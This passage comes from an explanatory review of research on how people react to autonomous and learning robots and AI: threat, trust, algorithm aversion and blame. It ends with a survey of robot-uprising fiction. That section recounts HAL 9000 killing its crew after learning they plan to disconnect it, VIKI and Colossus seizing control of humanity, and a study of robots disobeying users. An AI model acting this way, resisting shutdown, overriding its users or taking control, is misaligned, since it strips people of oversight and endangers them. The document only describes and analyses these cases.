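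The main finding was that, among people who felt they had little control, those who saw the robot as more independent had more negative attitudes. This link was weaker or absent among people who felt more in control. Control was therefore a moderator, a variable that changes the strength of a link. In the chain from autonomy to threat, control would have to be a mediator, meaning that autonomy reduces control and the loss of control produces the threat. The Austrian results are compatible with that chain but do not test it, and the experiment did not measure threat.

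The results also have weaknesses. The researchers measured perceived control with only two questions. They did not randomly assign anyone to feel in control, so some other difference between people could explain the pattern. They also removed nine participants who had not seen the robot's independence in the video as intended. This precaution is common, but it limits the results to people for whom step two of the chain had already happened.

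People don't always mind giving up control. In *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality*, a study of household tasks, participants felt less in control when a robot carried biscuits automatically than when it did so semi-automatically, but they preferred the automatic version. They considered booking a doctor's appointment the most critical of the four tasks, and they did not want the robot to choose the date because that made them feel infantilised. People therefore seem to mind losing control when something important is at stake or when the loss feels insulting.

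It is also uncertain whether losing a sense of control makes people feel threatened or the other way around. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* describes research in which seeing highly capable robots reduced people's feeling of mastery over their lives, which in turn increased their desire for clear social rankings. Feng Yu, a psychologist at Wuhan University who worked on the study, explained that robots pose realistic and identity threats and that these disrupt people's need for control, so in his account the threat comes first. Both could be true, since fear and helplessness may each cause the other. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some people real control over a robot, such as a working stop button, and see whether this reduced the threat they felt.

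### Human likeness and ability

A robot can also seem threatening when nobody has said anything about its independence. Yogeeswaran and colleagues used two real robots to vary how human a robot looked, and they also varied how well it supposedly performed. Geminoid HI-2 is an android whose hair, skin and clothes copy those of the engineer who built it. NAO is a humanoid with a head, arms and legs, but nobody would mistake it for a person.

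In a pilot study, 85 people watched one of the two robots give the same interview about its abilities. They rated the android as more humanlike (5.10 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale) but thought the two robots about equally able to lift heavy objects, play sports, play chess and solve puzzles. In the main study, 311 Americans watched a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with one of the robots. Half heard that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. The others heard only that the robots could do these things.

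These were the average scores:

| Robot and claim | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) | Support for robotics research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid that outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Participants who saw a human-looking android and heard that robots could outperform people felt clearly more threatened than the other groups. Neither the robot's human appearance nor its superior ability made a significant difference to threat without the other. Among participants who heard that robots could outperform people, those who saw the android scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher on realistic threat, and about 0.6 higher on identity threat, than those who saw the humanoid.

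The differences in support for research were less certain. The drop from 5.85 for the superior humanoid to 5.12 for the superior android was on the borderline of statistical significance. Without the comparison with humans, the android seemed to get slightly more support than the humanoid.

Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may assume a capable humanoid is still under human control, while a capable android would be hard to tell apart from a person in a conflict. If so, perceived control would also explain these results, but the researchers did not measure it. The two robots differed in other ways too, such as how friendly or repulsive they looked. Since the experiment used only one android and one humanoid, some of the difference may be a reaction to Geminoid HI-2's face.

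### An assistant that stops doing mathematics

Stories about machines often combine independence, disobedience, intelligence and feelings, so it is hard to know which of them people are reacting to. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Their subject was imaginary software, a "smart artificial assistant" called Corion that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

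The research began with three pilot studies of 374 American adults in total, to learn what ordinary people mean by "autonomy" and "sentience". In one, 124 people defined autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In another, 100 people ranked abilities by how closely they went with each word. Free will was central to both. Making one's own choices and changing one's goals were also central to autonomy, while emotions, pain and pleasure were central to sentience. The last pilot tested the descriptions of Corion on 150 people.

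The researchers then ran four experiments with 2,702 participants, and publicly registered their predictions and analyses in advance. In Experiment 1, 254 people read one of two lists of seven facts about Corion. In one list, Corion acts completely independently and can turn itself on at any time. For example, when a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room, Corion turns itself on, decides to give up its calculations and read about the properties of wind and heat, and goes on reading about the world for a long time. In the other list, Corion can never turn itself on, and when the breeze comes it stays off until someone needs a calculation.

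Corion's independence is milder than that of the robots in the 2017 video. It abandons its work, but nobody orders it to stop and it hurts no one. After the facts, all participants read about a day when Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home. Some may have felt sorry for Corion, which would make the experiment a fairly demanding test of whether independence frightens people.

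Participants rated how autonomous Corion seemed from 0 to 100, giving the independent version an average of 75 and the other version 12. They also rated statements about robots and AI in general on seven-point scales. Three of the statements measured perceived harm, such as that robots or AIs may harm future generations. Perceived harm was higher among people who had read about the independent Corion (effect size d = 0.28). Their support for banning advanced AI was only slightly higher (d = 0.12), and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three.

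People who read about the independent Corion saw more harm in AI than the other group did, by about half a point on the seven-point scale. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, 61% of those who read about the independent Corion would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the description made no difference. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the independent Corion would see more harm in AI about 58 times out of 100, and would rate Corion as more autonomous about 99 times out of 100.

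The description changed people's view of Corion greatly but their view of AI only slightly. Part of the gap comes from the questions, because people can find one imaginary assistant alarming without concluding that AI will harm future generations. But a result of 0.28 is smaller than one would expect if perceived autonomy were the main source of people's fear of AI, especially after such a strong description.

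### Autonomy compared with sentience

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 256 new participants and described Corion as sentient or not sentient. In the sentient version Corion feels "intense pleasure" when the cool breeze arrives and stays happy for the rest of the day. These are the effect sizes from the two experiments:

| Outcome | Autonomy (Experiment 1) | Sentience (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
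| Corion seems autonomous | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Corion seems sentient | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Corion seems to have a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AI is harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

Judging by these numbers, a machine that enjoys a breeze seems about as threatening as one that changes its own goals. But the facts about sentience also made Corion seem much more autonomous, even though they did not mention independence. This fits the pilot study, where people listed free will under both words. Readers may have feared the independence they assumed came with the feelings.

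Experiment 3 tested the effects of autonomy and sentience separately. Its 741 participants read facts about both qualities, with Corion described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy still increased perceived harm, but sentience no longer did. Sentience also slightly reduced support for bans, the opposite of its effect in Experiment 2. Pauketat and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the change. Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when news coverage of AI was different. Participants also read explicit labels for autonomy and sentience, which may have clashed with their own ideas of those qualities.

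In Experiment 4, the researchers removed the labels and roughly doubled the sample to 1,451. Again, autonomy increased perceived harm but sentience did not. A Corion that was both autonomous and sentient was not reliably more threatening than one that was only autonomous.

Autonomy therefore increased perceived harm in all three tests, so the effect is probably real, but its size varied. The d was 0.28 in Experiment 1, and the reported statistics for Experiments 3 and 4 convert to about 0.24 and 0.11. The largest experiment found the smallest effect. At a d of 0.11, a person who had read about an autonomous Corion would give a higher harm rating than a person who had read about a non-autonomous one only about 53 times out of 100. Relying on Experiment 1 alone would overestimate the effect.

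A meta-analysis of all four experiments, which pooled 42 effect sizes, found a larger average effect for sentience (d = 0.90) than for autonomy (d = 0.70). These averages cover all seven outcomes, including how autonomous and how sentient Corion seemed, which the descriptions were designed to change. Overall, sentience did more to change how people saw Corion and how they thought AI should be treated. But it was not necessarily more frightening, since only autonomy increased perceived harm when people read about both.

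### From feeling threatened to wanting a ban

Autonomy did not significantly increase support for bans in any of the three experiments that varied it. This could mean that feeling threatened does not change what people want governments to do. But people who saw more harm in AI supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58.

The missing effect on support for bans is less surprising once we calculate how large it should have been. Suppose that perceived harm causes support for bans, and that the correlation of 0.51 in Experiment 1 measures how strongly. A description that raises perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations should then raise support for bans by about 0.28 × 0.51 = 0.14, which is close to the observed effect of 0.12. An experiment would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, and Experiment 1 had 254. In Experiment 4, where the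 effect on perceived harm was smaller, the same calculation gives an effect of about 0.06, which would take more than 8,000 people to detect with the same probability.

These experiments were therefore too small to show whether threat affects policy views through this route. They suggest that one story about one independent machine won't change many people's minds about regulation. The questions may also have been too remote from the story. One of the three was about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with a story about an assistant that prefers to read about the wind.

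Złotowski and colleagues, by contrast, found more opposition to robotics research among people who had seen autonomous robots. Their participants watched a video of robots and heard that the robots could ignore commands, while Pauketat and colleagues' participants read about office software. Opposing research is also a milder step than supporting a ban. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

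### Threatened but not hostile

Feeling threatened does not always turn people against robots. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), some participants watched videos that made them more willing to believe robots could have a conscious mind. They saw robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness than the other participants did (5.06 against 4.08), but not as a greater threat to safety or jobs. Yet they were more comfortable with robots and thought better of companies that used them.

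This experiment varied whether robots had minds, not whether they acted independently, so it does not contradict the finding that autonomous robots make people more negative about robots. But it weakens the general claim that identity threat leads to dislike. People may feel that conscious robots would make humans less special and still prefer them to unconscious ones. That would fit the 2017 finding that realistic threat often explained more of people's negative attitudes than identity threat did.

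Autonomy had mixed effects in the Corion experiments too. Describing AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful but also made people more likely to say that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. The term "negative attitudes toward robots" therefore covers only part of their reaction.

### Independence without learning

These experiments all varied how independent, capable, humanlike or conscious a machine seemed. None told one group that a behaviour was programmed and another that the machine had learned it. People who read about Corion were told that it had changed its goal, but not whether a programmer had written a rule for changing goals or it had learned to change them in training.

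A machine can act independently without having learned its behaviour, or the reverse. A vacuum cleaner that starts at three in the morning is acting alone, but it follows a rule that a person wrote. A chatbot learned nearly everything it does, yet it may do nothing until someone types a question. Results about autonomous machines therefore don't necessarily apply to machines that learn.

The proposed vignette experiment on beliefs about programmed and learning robots could also test what frightens people about them. Everyone would read about a cleaning robot that stops work and follows a draught around the house, but only half would read that it learned to do this during training. If perceived autonomy frightens people, the learned version should be more threatening only to the extent that it makes the robot seem to decide for itself what to do. If people are afraid because nobody can look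 up the rule and check its next action, the learned version should be more threatening even to those who are sure that the robot has no will of its own.

Participants might also find the programmed version more disturbing. Someone who reads that a programmer deliberately wrote a rule for following draughts around people's homes might well question the programmer's motives, even if she is not afraid of the robot.

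## When people trust a learning machine, and whom they blame when it does harm

Learning makes a machine harder to predict, which gives people a reason to distrust it. But a machine that learns may also stop repeating its mistakes, and several experiments suggest that people trust a machine more when they believe it can improve. Most of these experiments used forecasting or recommendation software, not robots.

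### Why people give up on an algorithm

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) describe a tendency to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does better. By "algorithm" they mean any formula or rule for making forecasts. They introduce the tendency with an example similar to this one. A driver who tries a detour on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will probably keep trusting his hunches, but if his satnav had picked the same detour, he might stop using the satnav.

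The researchers ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In one, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model did the same task. At first, some participants saw how well the model did on 15 students, some saw how well they did themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own.

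The model missed a student's true rank by 22 percentile points on average, and participants missed by 27. Even so, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, and they rated their confidence in it lower, at about 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.1. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. People also became less willing to use the model when the task was to rank US states by number of air passengers, although its errors were about half as large as theirs.

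Participants had reason to lose some confidence in a model that missed by 22 points, but they forgave themselves for missing by 27, probably because they expected to get better. According to Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, Dietvorst's participants thought that algorithms were better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that people were much better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect an algorithm to keep making an error that a person would learn to avoid.

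The participants were right about this model. Its makers had based it on the records of hundreds of past students and did not update it during the experiment, so it resembled a robot whose maker has switched off its learning. But the participants hardly learned either. In one study, all 206 participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result each time, and their average error only fell from 29.1 points during practice to 28.6 points afterwards.

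### Software that improves while people watch

Berger and colleagues tested whether people would forgive software that visibly improved. Their 452 participants imagined managing a call centre and estimated how many calls it would receive in a day, using six clues such as the day of the week and recent sales. The researchers told some participants that their adviser was an industry expert and others that it was prediction software. After eight practice rounds, participants made a final estimate that affected their pay. They then saw the adviser's estimate and could revise their own.

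The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 4,000 calls, sees the adviser's figure of 5,000 and changes their estimate to 4,400, they have given the advice a weight of 400/1,000, or 40%.

Some participants saw no advice until the final round. Others saw the adviser's estimates throughout the practice rounds. For some of these the adviser's error stayed at around 5.5%, and for the rest it started at 12% and shrank every round. By the eighth round both kinds of adviser had an error of 4.5%. These were the average weights that participants gave to the final advice:

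| What participants had seen | Human expert | Prediction software |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier advice | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Adviser that did not improve | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Adviser that improved | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Participants who had watched the software fail to improve gave its advice only about half as much weight as those who had never seen its work. Software that improved kept most of its influence, although its average error over the practice rounds was slightly larger than that of the software that did not improve (6.3% against 5.5%). The evidence that people held errors against the software more than against the expert is weaker, because the gap between 64.2% and 39.9% was only borderline statistically significant.

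Improvement increased participants' trust in the software, but not in a human expert with exactly the same record. This difference makes more sense if participants already assumed that a person could learn and needed to see the software do it. They might instead have trusted the improving software for its recent results, without thinking about learning, since it had become slightly more accurate than the other version by the last few practice rounds. But that simpler explanation doesn't fit as well with the result for the human expert.

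### Telling people that an algorithm learns

People rarely get to watch software improve round by round. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) ran seven preregistered studies to test whether describing that improvement would be enough to make people trust an algorithm. The first confirmed that people consider algorithms less able to learn than humans. When asked about learning to recommend treatment for a disease, participants rated humans' ability at 5.78 out of 7 and algorithms' at 4.60.

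In a later study, 400 people read the performance record of either a psychologist or an algorithm that evaluated personality traits. Participants who saw only an overall accuracy of 80% trusted the algorithm less than the psychologist (4.48 against 4.96 out of 7). Others read that accuracy had been 60% in the first three months, 70% in the first six months and 80% in the first year. Their trust in the algorithm averaged 5.00, while trust in the psychologist was almost the same as in the first group, at 4.97.

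The improving record also affected people's choices. Reich and colleagues asked 300 people to choose between an algorithm and a psychologist about whom they knew nothing else. Participants could earn a $1 bonus by picking the more accurate one. When they knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 27% chose it. The share was 51% when they read that it was right 80% of the time, and 66% when they read that it had improved to 80%.

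Some people may have chosen the improving algorithm because they worked out how accurate it had become. If it was right 70% of the time in the first six months and 80% over the whole year, it was right about 90% of the time in the second six months, assuming the same number of evaluations in each half. That is a good reason to prefer it to an algorithm that was right 80% of the time throughout.

Another of their studies avoids this problem because it gave no record. Two hundred people chose whether to estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to software, and they could earn a 10-cent bonus if the estimate was close to an art curator's. The share who chose the software was 44% when the researchers called it an "algorithm" and 67% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm". The researchers did not explain the term or ask participants for their reasons, so some may have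 preferred the second name because it sounded more advanced. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) describes five further studies, with 1,167 participants, in which people made more use of algorithms for financial or healthcare tasks when the algorithms had a "learning" label.

Evidence that a machine learns can make people more favourable to it without making them prefer it to a human. In their last study, Reich and colleagues asked 800 people whether an art curator or an algorithm should select an artwork for them, on a scale from 0 (the curator) to 100 (the algorithm). Participants who read that a growing share of the algorithm's selections had sold averaged 48, still slightly on the curator's side, compared with 41 among those who read only its latest sales figure.

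In all these studies, "learning" also meant getting better, but in practice it doesn't always. The robot in the cluttered hallway, for example, learned to drive at walls again. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that real systems can get worse for a while as they learn, and that their experiment did not test how users would react to this. A buyer can't tell from the word "learning" on a box whether the product will improve.

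In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that participants were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm's forecasts when they could modify them, even slightly. This suggests that people want to keep some control. If so, a robot that overrules them would probably lose their trust.

### A robot that disobeys in order to help

A robot can overrule its user without losing their trust, according to *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026). In four online experiments, participants played a game in which they chose a box, worth a certain number of points, for an on-screen robot to collect. The researchers described some of the robots as autonomous, and these could disobey by collecting a different box. Some disobeyed to get the player a better result, while others disobeyed but got the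 same result as the player's choice would have. The researchers then measured trust with a second game, of a kind in which players usually decide how much to entrust to a partner.

Players generally trusted a robot more when its disobedience helped them than when it made no difference. The exception was a robot that disobeyed to save the player from losses but did not do so reliably. Both robots in this comparison disobeyed, so it does not show that people trust a helpfully disobedient robot more than an obedient one.

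Trust was unrelated to how in control players felt. In the first two experiments, players felt more in control with robots whose disobedience made no difference, but in the last two they felt more in control with robots whose disobedience helped. The first two experiments also included robots that always obeyed and robots that acted at random, so players there may have judged the disobedient robots by a different standard.

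These results complicate the idea that people feel threatened by autonomous robots because they have lost control of them. In the 2017 video experiment, viewers heard that robots could disregard commands and had to imagine what the robots might do. Woźniak and colleagues let players see the outcomes, which were often good and at worst a few lost points. People might feel differently if a helpful robot overruled them while it was driving their car.

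Players also disagreed about how cooperative the helpful robot was. Their ratings fell into two clusters, one high and one low, so the average describes neither group well. Some players seem to have seen the robot as a good partner, and others as one that wouldn't listen.

### What people want a machine to learn

The software in the call-centre experiment learned about telephone calls, whereas many household devices learn about their owners. Owners may be less pleased when a device gets better at learning about them.

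For *Strangers in the Room*, Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2020) surveyed 120 UK owners of smart devices and then interviewed 15 people. The interviewees were given cards naming functions, such as "Learns" and "Voice Control", to place beside pictures of a thermostat, a speaker, a fridge and other devices. The researchers then asked what would worry them about each device and whether removing a function would help.

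The interviewees were happy for devices to learn from direct teaching, such as a thermostat learning from their daily adjustments or lights learning from explicit instructions. "You'd want your TV to learn what you like to watch," said one. They were less comfortable when a device learned from information they had not meant to give it, or learned about something personal. One did not want a fridge to "judge what I was eating". Another said of a device that learned too much, "it's like it's got a mind of its own". This person seems to have objected to what the device had found out rather than to anything it had done on its own.

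One interviewee said that a device doing his shopping might order the wrong things, because he might not want the same food this week as last week. But a device that learned to anticipate such changes would know "far more about me than you would like it to". The studies of algorithm aversion are only a limited guide to this situation, since nobody in them had to give up any privacy for the software to improve.

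Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these views are. A larger study of British opinion asked about different uses of machine learning. The polling firm Ipsos MORI carried it out for the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, and interviewed a representative sample of 978 people face to face. Sample (2017), in *Artificial intelligence survey finds UK public broadly optimistic*, reported the share who thought the benefits of each use outweighed the risks:

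- 61% for facial recognition systems that learn to recognise criminals on CCTV;
- 22% for military robots that use machine learning to make their own decisions;
- 18% for computers that learn to play the stock market.

All three systems learn, so the differences in support must come from other factors, such as what the systems are for and what happens when they fail. The support for facial recognition is surprising given the interviews, because people who walk past a camera have not chosen to have their faces scanned. Respondents may have accepted this because they expected the system to be used to find other people.

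The other 78% were not necessarily against military robots, since respondents could also say that the risks and benefits were balanced. When asked about machine learning in general, 36% gave that answer and nearly a third thought the risks were greater. It is also unclear how much of the worry about military robots was about their ability to learn. A gun that fires by itself according to fixed rules might be just as unpopular, and pollsters would have to ask about both kinds of weapon to find out.

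### The responsibility gap

If a military robot kills the wrong person, people will want to know who is responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly take the blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
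2. The makers and operators of a machine that goes on learning cannot predict, even in principle, what it will do later.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame them for what it does later.

If the machine cannot bear moral responsibility either, nobody is left to blame. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, so he concluded that society would have to face this gap in responsibility.

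To test the argument, suppose the robot in the cluttered hallway breaks a visitor's ankle after it has learned to drive at walls again. The maker had tested the robot, and it had turned at every wall. The owner had only left a shoe rack in the hallway. Nobody had written a rule for driving at walls or known that the robot would start doing it.

But the maker knew she had left the learning on. Although she could not foresee the shoe rack, she could foresee that the robot's behaviour might drift in some homes, and she could have frozen its values or limited its speed. Few people would excuse someone for letting an untrained dog loose in a playground just because she could not predict which child it would bite. On this view, Matthias asks for too much foresight, because a maker can be responsible for taking a risk without being able to predict exactly how it will turn out.

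The gap is harder to dismiss when everyone has been careful. If the maker tested the robot in hundreds of cluttered hallways and it still hurt someone in a way no expert had anticipated, blaming her for taking the risk seems harsh. Critics of Matthias can reply that this is an ordinary accident, like the failure of a well-maintained lift, and that accidents often have no culprit. Matthias's defenders would then have to explain why harm from a learning machine is different. They might argue that the lift malfunctioned, while the robot's learning worked as designed.

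The argument is also weaker for machines that have stopped learning, because a maker who freezes a robot's values can test the same values the customer will get.

### Blaming the robot

Matthias was asking who deserves blame. Psychologists have studied whom people actually blame, and many people seem quite willing to blame the machine.

In three experiments, researchers described harm involving machines and asked participants about blame. In the first two, they called the machine an "autonomous robot" for some participants and a "machine" for others. Participants thought the autonomous robot had more agency, roughly the capacity to think and act for itself, and blamed it more. In the third, about a civilian's death, participants assigned more agency and blame to a more sophisticated military robot than to a less sophisticated one. The researchers found no evidence that people blamed robots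 more because they thought robots could feel.

The first and third experiments also measured blame for the humans responsible for operating the machines safely. Participants blamed these people about as much whichever machine was involved, so the extra blame for the robot did not reduce the blame for them. This is possible because people don't have to divide a fixed amount of blame. For example, a diner with food poisoning can blame the cook for serving old chicken and blame the manager just as much for ignoring a broken fridge.

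The wording of the first two experiments leaves some doubt about what caused the effect, because an "autonomous robot" differs from a "machine" both in being autonomous and in being a robot. Participants may have found the robot easier to blame because they pictured something with a face and arms.

In another experiment, 40 undergraduates played a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize with Robovie, a humanlike robot with a face and arms. According to the University of Washington, whose psychologists led the research, every student found at least the seven objects needed to win, but Robovie claimed they had found only five. Most students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame for the loss of their prize.

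That is 26 of 40 students, so the share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. All the students met the same robot, so the experiment cannot show what made them blame it. The reason cannot be that Robovie was making its own decisions, because a researcher hidden in another room controlled it. The students blamed it because of how it seemed to them. People who blame a remote-controlled robot on that basis are unlikely to check whether a machine has learned anything before they blame it.

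People who operate a robot may see their responsibility for its actions differently from how others see it. *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, a summary of work by Woźniak and other researchers, describes a study in which participants remotely controlled a real humanoid robot. The more the robot did on its own, the less responsible participants felt for the outcome. In the experiments on blame, however, participants did not excuse the humans when the robot seemed more autonomous. The studies used different machines and asked different questions, but if both findings are right, an operator could feel little responsibility for harm that others blame her for.

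### Does learning itself shift blame?

None of these studies compared a machine that learned its behaviour with one that followed a written rule. The three experiments on blame covered the people who kept the machines safe, not the people who made them. The studies therefore don't show whether learning, as distinct from autonomy, shifts blame from makers to machines.

Learning could increase blame for the machine by making it seem more like an agent. People who hear that a delivery robot "taught itself" to cut across pavements may imagine that it considered the alternatives and chose that route. The three experiments suggest that people would then blame the robot more, but not that they would blame its maker less.

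The maker might also benefit because people often go easier on someone who could not have known what would happen. Many adults in the Searchlight poll thought that programmers had written the rules AI follows when it writes. Someone who believes this may suppose that a programmer wrote or approved a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. If she learns that nobody did, she might accuse the company of carelessness instead of malice.

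She might also become angrier, because a company that admits it cannot predict what its product will say gives her a new reason to ask why it released the product. Whether people excuse the maker because a machine learned its behaviour probably depends on whether they think the maker took precautions, and on who taught the machine. For example, few people will blame the manufacturer if an owner rewards a robot for chasing the neighbour's cat.

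Learning could also affect how quickly people forgive the machine. Reich and colleagues found that people trusted an algorithm more when they believed it could learn from its mistakes, but those mistakes were minor ones: misjudged personalities and bad romantic matches. Knowing that a delivery robot has learned from its mistake is unlikely to comfort someone whose dog it ran over.

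## How robot-uprising films explain the rebellion

Few people have seen a robot attack anyone outside a film. Screenwriters usually give a reason for the attack, because audiences want to know why a machine built to serve people would attack them. In robot-uprising films, the reasons fall roughly into four groups. The machine may follow its instructions too literally or receive conflicting ones. It may learn so much that its makers lose control of it. It may become conscious and resent how people treat it. Finally, it may break down or obey a malicious owner.

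Many stories combine several of these reasons, and some leave the reason unclear. In a few of the best-known films, the machine does harm because it follows its programming.

### The first robots

The pattern goes back to *R.U.R.*, a play the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) calls it the first science fiction story about a machine rebellion. The play also introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, meaning forced labour.

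In Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an island factory makes robots from flesh mixed in kneading troughs and nerves spun in a mill, and sells them as cheap workers. The managers insist that robots want nothing. Now and then a robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and blame a manufacturing flaw, but Helena Glory, a visitor who hopes to liberate the robots, says it is the soul. They disagree about this before any robot has rebelled.

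Ten years later, a robot called Radius smashes the statues in the drawing room. He has a better brain than the other robots, and Helena had him put in the library so he could read everything. He tells her he doesn't want a master, then says he wants to be master over people. Soon a ship brings bales of leaflets in which the robots declare man their enemy and order robots everywhere to kill all humans, spare the factories and go back to work. Domin, the general manager, wonders who taught them such phrases.

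While the robots surround the house, the people inside argue about whose fault it is. Dr Gall, head of the experimental department, confesses that he secretly changed the robots' "irritability". He believes they revolted because this change meant they "ceased to be machines" and began to hate humans. Helena says he did it because she wanted him to. *RUR*, an online guide to the play, explains that she had asked a scientist to modify some robots so that their souls might develop. But Gall also calls it criminal of Europe to have taught robots to fight, and governments had already used them as soldiers in many wars. Alquist, the builder, blames everyone, including himself, for pursuing profit and progress.

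Čapek therefore attributes the revolt to both the robots' awakening and human misuse, with learning playing a smaller part. Radius has read a library of books, but the robots who print the leaflets have not, so the revolt doesn't depend on reading. According to the same guide, the robots remember everything but never think of anything new, which is close to what Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine.

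### Asimov's laws

The American writer Isaac Asimov grew tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers. He called the irrational fear of robots the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. In the novel, the creature becomes violent only after its maker runs away from it and other people reject it, whereas the famous film versions make it look dangerous from the start. Asimov saw robots as manufactured objects and expected engineers to build safeguards into them, just as knives have hilts and stairs have banisters.

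His own safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in the story "Runaround". *I, Robot*, an Encyclopedia.com article about the collection that includes it, dates the story to 1942. In outline, the laws are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

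The laws did not stop things going wrong in Asimov's stories. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury need selenium to stay alive, and they casually order a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. The pool is dangerous to Speedy, and the makers have strengthened its Third Law because the robot was expensive. The closer Speedy gets to the pool, the more strongly the Third Law pushes it back. At a certain distance the push balances the order, and Speedy runs round and round the pool, though it has neither learned anything nor rebelled. One of the men finally walks into danger to trigger the First Law, which overrides everything else.

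Goode describes the Frankenstein complex as the fear that machine learning could let technology evolve independently of what people intend, so that disaster may strike despite carefully programmed safeguards. Learning is the main danger in this version, whereas Asimov complained that people feared robots whether or not they could learn.

### Following orders too well

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. HAL reports that a part is about to fail, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong with it, and mission control concludes that HAL has made a mistake. The astronauts privately agree to disconnect HAL if it is wrong again. HAL reads their lips, then kills one of them and cuts off life support to three others who are hibernating. When the survivor shuts HAL down, a recorded message reveals that HAL had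 known the mission's secret purpose, which had been kept from the two astronauts.

Goode describes HAL's change from a "supercilious yet benign assistant" into a murderous psychopath without explaining it, and Kubrick doesn't explain it either. A viewer can blame a fault, HAL's wish not to be switched off, or the strain of keeping a secret from the crew. Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick, gave the last explanation in his novel, and the sequel *2010* (1984) does the same. HAL's designers had built it to report information accurately, but officials then ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. Killing the crew would remove the conflict because HAL would have nobody left to deceive.

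*I, Robot* (2004) uses Asimov's title and laws in a new story. VIKI, a robot manufacturer's central computer, sends the company's newest robots to confine people to their homes and use force on anyone who resists. She still follows the First Law as she understands it. She argues that people start wars and poison the planet, so a machine that must keep humanity from harm has to take charge of it, even if some humans die. She also says her understanding of the laws has evolved, which suggests she reached this interpretation through some kind of learning.

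Asimov had written a calmer version in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which complex machines run the Earth. According to EBSCO's guide to his stories, the machines make human conflicts avoidable and themselves indispensable. In the film *I, Robot*, the hero, Sonny, is a robot whose maker made him able to disobey the Three Laws. He dreams, wants to be free and helps to destroy VIKI. People in the 2017 video experiment felt more threatened by robots that could disregard human commands, but in the film that ability helps to save people.

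### Learning and taking over

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives a computer, Colossus, control of the country's nuclear missiles because a machine will not panic or act out of anger. Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet machine, Guardian, and asks to communicate with it. The two start by exchanging simple arithmetic and within hours go beyond any mathematics that people know. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles to force them to restore it. Colossus ends up ruling the world and announces that it has done what people built it to do, which was to prevent war.

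Rapid learning makes Colossus impossible to outwit but doesn't give it a motive to rebel. It still pursues the aim its makers gave it, but in a way they did not want. This is close to specification gaming, so Colossus could just as well go in the same group as VIKI.

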